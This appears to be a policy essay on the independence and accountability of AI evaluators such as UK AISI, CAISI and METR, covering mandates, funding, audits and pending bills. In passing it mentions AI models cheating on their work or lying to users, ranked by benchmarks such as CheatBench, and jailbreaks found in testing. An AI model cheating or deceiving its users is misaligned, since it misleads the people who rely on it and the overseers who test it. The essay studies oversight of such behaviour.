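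Security researchers deal with a similar conflict by setting a deadline in advance. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the flaw is fixed. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosure made a manufacturer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because a lab may never fix them completely. An evaluator could still set a date for publishing how long the jailbreak took to find and what the model then did, without publishing the prompt.

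## Mandates, independence and accountability

Publishing an evaluator's findings leaves open what the evaluator is for, who can dismiss its director and who can overrule it. Governments have argued over the same questions about central banks for decades. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, drew on that experience in *Unelected Power* (2018), a book about when a democracy should give power to unelected officials.

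### Tucker's conditions

Tucker makes a narrower case for independent officials than many of their defenders do. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise alone does not justify independence, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. But politicians find it hard to make credible commitments. A government may promise low inflation and then cut interest rates before an election, so people learn to distrust the promise. A central banker with a secure job and a reputation to protect is easier to believe.

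The public can hold an official to a promise only if it knows what the promise was. *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker, 2020) compares a mandate to meet a stated inflation target with a mandate to maintain "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term". Anyone can check whether a central bank has met the target by looking up the inflation rate, but a bank with the vaguer mandate can nearly always argue that it has complied.

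Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the book's full list of conditions. The main ones are:

- Elected legislators set a clear purpose that outsiders can monitor, after wide public debate.
- Legislators also set limits on the body's powers and a procedure for emergencies.
- The body publishes the principles it will follow where it has discretion.
- It does not make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.
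- The legislature can oversee how well the body does its job and, separately, whether the job still makes sense.

Tucker also asks officials to stay out of the many political issues beyond their mandate, a form of self-restraint that no law can fully enforce. The European Central Bank's 2011 advice to Italy on opening up local services would not meet this standard.

UK AISI and CAISI are not independent agencies in Tucker's sense. Ministers can reorganise either one, and neither makes binding decisions. By his argument this is mostly right, since they mainly offer expertise. But governments have a commitment problem with test results. A minister wants everyone to believe before a test that the result will be honest, but may later want to soften a bad result for a company whose investment the country needs, or play up a bad result for a foreign rival. There is therefore a good case for protecting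 the findings, and the people who write them, from political interference. That case does not extend to decisions about releasing a model, which should rest with people voters can remove.

### How UK AISI and CAISI measure up

Ministers set the purposes of both institutes and can change them without a vote. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave it the duty to resist foreign regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Its testing work hardly changed, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

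CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation fits badly with its testing of AI models. A CAISI report that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign government justify rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. Tucker would give a body several missions only if they are intrinsically connected and combining them produces materially better results.

UK AISI's purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. This is more coherent, but an institute could hardly fail at it. Ministers could make the purpose easier to monitor by promising, for example, that UK AISI will test every frontier model before its release in Britain and publish a summary within a month. If a lab then refused access, the public would see that UK AISI had missed its target.

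When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any AI system safe. That limit is real, but it rests on a policy statement, and neither institute's remit specifies when staff may ask for a delay. Tucker also wants governments to decide in advance what happens when an emergency takes a body to the limits of its powers. In June 2026 American officials were improvising, and CAISI had no settled role in the decision on Anthropic's models.

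UK AISI explains its test methods in detail, but its reports contain much less about how it decides when to warn a lab privately, tell ministers or publish. In January 2025, the American institute sought public comment on draft guidelines on the misuse of AI models, according to Brookings, but these were mainly advice to developers. The US government has withheld the testing framework that would show how officials use their discretion.

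**Choices about values.** Tests can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but deciding whether that is too often for the model to go on sale means weighing the danger against the benefits, including the benefits to those who would use the model for defence. Both institutes mostly leave that decision to others. They still make value judgements when they choose which risks to test, because a team that spends its year on cyberattacks has less time for fraud or sexualised images. Choosing which companies get early access to a powerful model is a larger value judgement, because it affects who gains and who loses. Under the June executive order, developers and officials make that choice together. Tucker's conditions would keep a testing institute well away from it.

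**Answerability and restraint.** Both institutes answer to legislators mainly through ministers. UK AISI's November letter to the prime minister was about whether people can keep control of advanced AI, which is plainly within its purpose. Jade Leung's two roles make restraint harder, because a prime minister's AI adviser may well have to give views on jobs, schools or economic growth, and outsiders could take them for the institute's. CAISI has the opposite problem, since it isn't publishing and so has little opportunity to overstep in public.

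### CAISI's missing director

A testing body can lose its leader abruptly when its purpose and leadership depend on the goodwill of the government of the day, as happened at CAISI. In April 2026 it lost its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days. The White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder version, citing sources who said the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

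Someone who recently worked at a lab has a conflict of interest in testing that lab's models, especially when the lab is fighting the government in court. Existing federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises otherwise. Following this rule would have been inconvenient for the head of a centre with only five major American labs to test, but the same rule would have applied to everyone.

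Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on 30 June, was running both the centre and NIST.

The reporting lines had meanwhile become tangled. In about April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre from the White House. The three senior CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move in October would report to both men, according to CNA. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff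 at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). A new Super Intelligence Force coordinates AI policy, and its leaders report to President Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal and the halt to publication support this concern, though no one has identified a finding that officials changed.

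Others expect the arrangement to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official defended the October move by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This is plausible too, because CAISI's distance from the people making decisions was one reason its tests had so little influence in June.

Both readings could be right, since an institute can gain access to the president and lose its ability to contradict him in public. UK AISI is also close to the head of government, and the British government chose to move it closer. But its reporting line is official, it has directors, and it still publishes results that embarrass powerful companies. So proximity to political leaders seems less dangerous than informal arrangements and public silence. This is consistent with Tucker's rules, which would let politicians override an independent body only through a power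 written into law and require them to tell the legislature when they used it.

If CAISI starts publishing again under a permanent director and its results begin to affect decisions, the optimists will have been right. So far, the public has seen the arrangement's drawbacks but none of its promised benefits.

### Bills and plans to strengthen the institutes

| Proposal | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
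|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Puts CAISI into law and raises its funding to $20 million | Passed committee in June; no floor vote reported |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Authorises $100 million a year for CAISI and has it license auditors | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Requires independent audits of the largest developers | In committee |
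| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Puts CAISI into law and widens its testing work | Introduced in February; no vote reported |
| American AI Security Act (House) | Makes NSA review compulsory before release | In committee since November |
| British statutory footing | Would put UK AISI at arm's length from ministers | Promised in 2024; no statute yet |
| Tillipman's plan | CAISI sets public standards and accredited assessors do the testing | A published proposal |

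The AI Security and Innovation Act has the broadest support, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and the committee put off the question of larger funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's role in promoting business can conflict with safety work.

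The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have funded CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. As a single bill it could have gone to eight committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse.

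Almost everyone involved wants to put CAISI into law, but they disagree about its purpose. At a hearing in January, Obernolte called its model evaluations essential for equipping regulators and said it was unhealthy for every new administration to create its own agency. Kratsios also supported a permanent centre, but wanted it to focus on standards (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). A centre that mainly wrote standards could satisfy Kratsios without ever giving a lab unwelcome findings. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act lists more concrete testing tasks, such as building teams to attack and defend AI systems (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*).

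Tucker predicts this sort of vagueness, because legislators save time and avoid blame by giving an agency an unclear mandate and leaving the hard choices to unelected officials. A law could easily make CAISI permanent without making it independent, since the White House could still remove its director in four days. To protect CAISI's findings, Congress would also have to address the director's term and the right to publish.

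In Britain, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in November 2024 that a planned AI bill would turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body and make the labs' testing commitments binding. The institute still has no statute of its own, and the 2026 move towards the prime minister's office takes it further from arm's-length status. Ministers would find it harder to silence an arm's-length institute, but its directors might lose some of the access that got their November letter read.

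Tillipman would divide the work instead. CAISI would keep the public standard, and accredited outside assessors would do much of the testing in secure facilities. She designed this partly to answer the objection that a single institution with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies and lobbyists. The plan would also give developers a visible standard to argue about, whereas under the June order the NSA shares its assessments with them only "as appropriate". But the plan depends on having enough competent, independent assessors, and there are not many yet.

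### Who pays the private evaluators

Private evaluators are independent of ministers but often depend on the labs. The big labs' chief executives praise outside evaluation, but the labs can limit an evaluator's access or stop using its services, as the Associated Press noted. Evaluators understand this without being threatened.

The evaluators differ in their financial ties to labs. METR is funded by donations and has declined payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Irregular, a company, announced $80 million in funding in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia had also invested in OpenAI. Gray Swan has run a bug bounty for Anthropic and ranks Anthropic's models against competitors' models. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's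 safety committee. Gray Swan later ranked an OpenAI model first for not cheating.

Kolter's other job does not make the ranking wrong, and OpenAI may have built the model that cheats least. But the rival CheatBench put an Anthropic model first, and a reader choosing between the two results would want to know about that job.

Contracts can also restrict what an evaluator publishes. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. It is reasonable for a lab to check a report for trade secrets, but when the lab must approve the whole text, readers can't tell what it would have refused to approve.

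OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test made by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. The contract stopped Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch held back a separate set of problems to check for cheating, and there is no proof that OpenAI trained on the rest. The secrecy still damaged trust in the test, and Epoch could have avoided most of that damage by insisting on disclosure before it signed the contract.

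People often move between labs and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI, as did Leung and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institutes probably couldn't have found people who understood frontier models in 2023 any other way. The worry is that evaluators will be lenient towards labs that might later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. AI evaluators have fewer possible employers than patent examiners do, and those employers pay much more.

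### Independence rules for auditors

Financial auditing has the most developed rules on independence, largely because of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, an American accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Lead partners must rotate off an audit after five years. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a public board inspects the auditor's work. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar cooling-off period now. Rotation would be harder, because a lab that had to change evaluators every few years would soon run out of good ones.

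AI has only parts of such a system. ISO/IEC 17025, a general international standard, requires testing laboratories to be impartial and competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's AI management system. The certificate covers how the company organises its work, and a buyer can learn little from it about whether a particular model will help someone build a weapon.

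The Great American AI Act draft would have gone further by having CAISI license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Frontier developers would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. The FRONTIER Act would still require outside review. Its main difficulty is political, because it would override some state laws. Trahan offered on 19 November to let states keep stricter rules, but no revised text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

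A licence doesn't help much if the lab still chooses and pays its auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one kind of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less.

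The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund alone mattered. A measurement of chimney smoke is also easier to recheck than a two-week search for jailbreaks. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than anyone has about AI audits, and it suggests a cheap addition to both Tillipman's plan and the House bills. Labs could pay into a fund, and CAISI could choose the assessor. The companies that signed the White House Accord are instead hiring their own assessors.

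Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He has a point about clearances when a review involves secret intelligence on weapons, but a clearance doesn't help a tester check whether an agent cheats on its work or lies to its user.

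### Who can call an evaluator to account

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part test of accountability: information, debate and judgment. It rates the FDA's regulation of medical devices as strong on all three, because companies must supply evidence, advisory committees debate it, and the agency can recall a product. The ratings are one person's, but the test is useful. It also applies to evaluators, which can themselves be careless, biased or wrong.

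Legislative committees are the most important forum for both institutes, and they work best when they have time and expert help. In 2021 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee examined the Bank of England's huge purchases of government bonds. The Bank's website described two ways the purchases helped the economy, by lowering interest rates and raising asset prices. Adair Turner, a former financial regulator, told the committee that they also helped by making it easier for the government to run large deficits. Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, recounts this episode and the committee's later inquiry into the Bank's independence, which she advised. No court would have raised Turner's point, because nobody was accusing the Bank of breaking the law. A committee could similarly ask UK AISI which warnings labs had ignored, and take the most sensitive answers in private.

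Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and with them the committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers are promising investigations of AI companies and many subpoenas. A subpoena could reveal who told CAISI to stop publishing and why. It could also make the centre's staff witnesses in a fight between the parties, and technical staff with offers from the labs may leave to avoid that.

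**State auditors** are slower and usually calmer. The National Audit Office in Britain and the Government Accountability Office in the United States can examine whether an institute spends its money well and follows its own procedures. British law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of policy objectives, so it could examine whether UK AISI tested the models it planned to test, but not whether ministers gave the institute the right job. Auditors can't force changes themselves, but they report to legislators, who may act.

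Courts can stop an institute from exceeding its powers or coercing a lab, but a bad evaluation that leads to no formal decision will rarely reach a judge.

**Appeals** could help a lab that thinks a finding is mistaken. Since 1994, American bank regulators have had to offer banks an internal appeal against important findings and appoint an ombudsman. Banks have rarely used the appeals, probably because they will face the same examiners again the next year. AI evaluators could offer a simpler process, in which a second team reruns the disputed test and the institute publishes both results. A lab would risk less goodwill by asking for a rerun than by accusing the testers of error.

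**Ombudsmen** investigate complaints of poor administration, often from people who can't afford to sue. The European Ombudsman can investigate complaints about the EU AI Office. But ombudsmen can usually only make recommendations. When the European Ombudsman asked the European Central Bank to release its letter to Ireland, the bank declined. The United States has no general federal ombudsman.

Most public accountability mechanisms do not cover private evaluators. A legislature can invite METR's staff to give evidence, and a lab can sue for breach of contract, but a customer who relied on a careless private evaluation has no obvious place to complain. The main checks on private evaluators are their donors and their need to protect their reputations. A licensing body that could suspend auditors would fill part of the gap.

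### Whether formal powers would cost the labs' trust

Defenders of voluntary testing fear that giving an evaluator legal powers would make labs less candid with it. This worry is strongest when the same body collects the evidence and imposes the penalty.

Accident investigation suggests a way to separate investigation from enforcement. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't fine an airline or ground its fleet. Congress moved the board out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because it might have to criticise the department. The transportation secretary must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Manufacturers still lend their engineers to its investigations, and they have strong reason to, since the investigations will go ahead with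 or without them.

England did something similar for hospitals. An investigator of patient-safety failures began work in 2017 without a statutory basis. In 2023 it gained legal powers to require evidence and was barred from disclosing most of what witnesses tell it. Parliament evidently thought that people compelled to give evidence would still speak candidly if the law protected them. There has been little time to see whether this works, and in 2025 the government accepted a proposal to fold the investigator into the care regulator. The NTSB is not safe from politics either, as President Trump removed its vice chair in 2025.

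Under this arrangement, an AI institute would have the right to test models and receive a written reply to its findings, while ministers or a regulator would decide whether to hold a model back. A lab could still do the minimum by handing over the model without explaining how its monitoring works. The institute would lose useful information, but the loss would be limited because the lab would know that the institute could publish an unflattering report if the lab didn't help it understand the system.

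The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Mike Lawler, a Republican, on 10 November, would test the fear much more severely. Developers would have to give the NSA a covered model before release, and could generally deploy it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The review would last 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Because the NSA would test models, advise developers and act as gatekeeper for release, engineers would have good reason to be guarded with the agency. But the fixed deadline would give labs a protection they lacked in June 2026.

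Britain would gain less than the United States from a legal power to compel testing, because its law would reach fewer models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British right to test models sold in Britain would not have covered it. A broader right would have made the company choose between a British law and a White House request. Either way, UK AISI would still have needed Anthropic to want its opinion and the US government to allow the testing.
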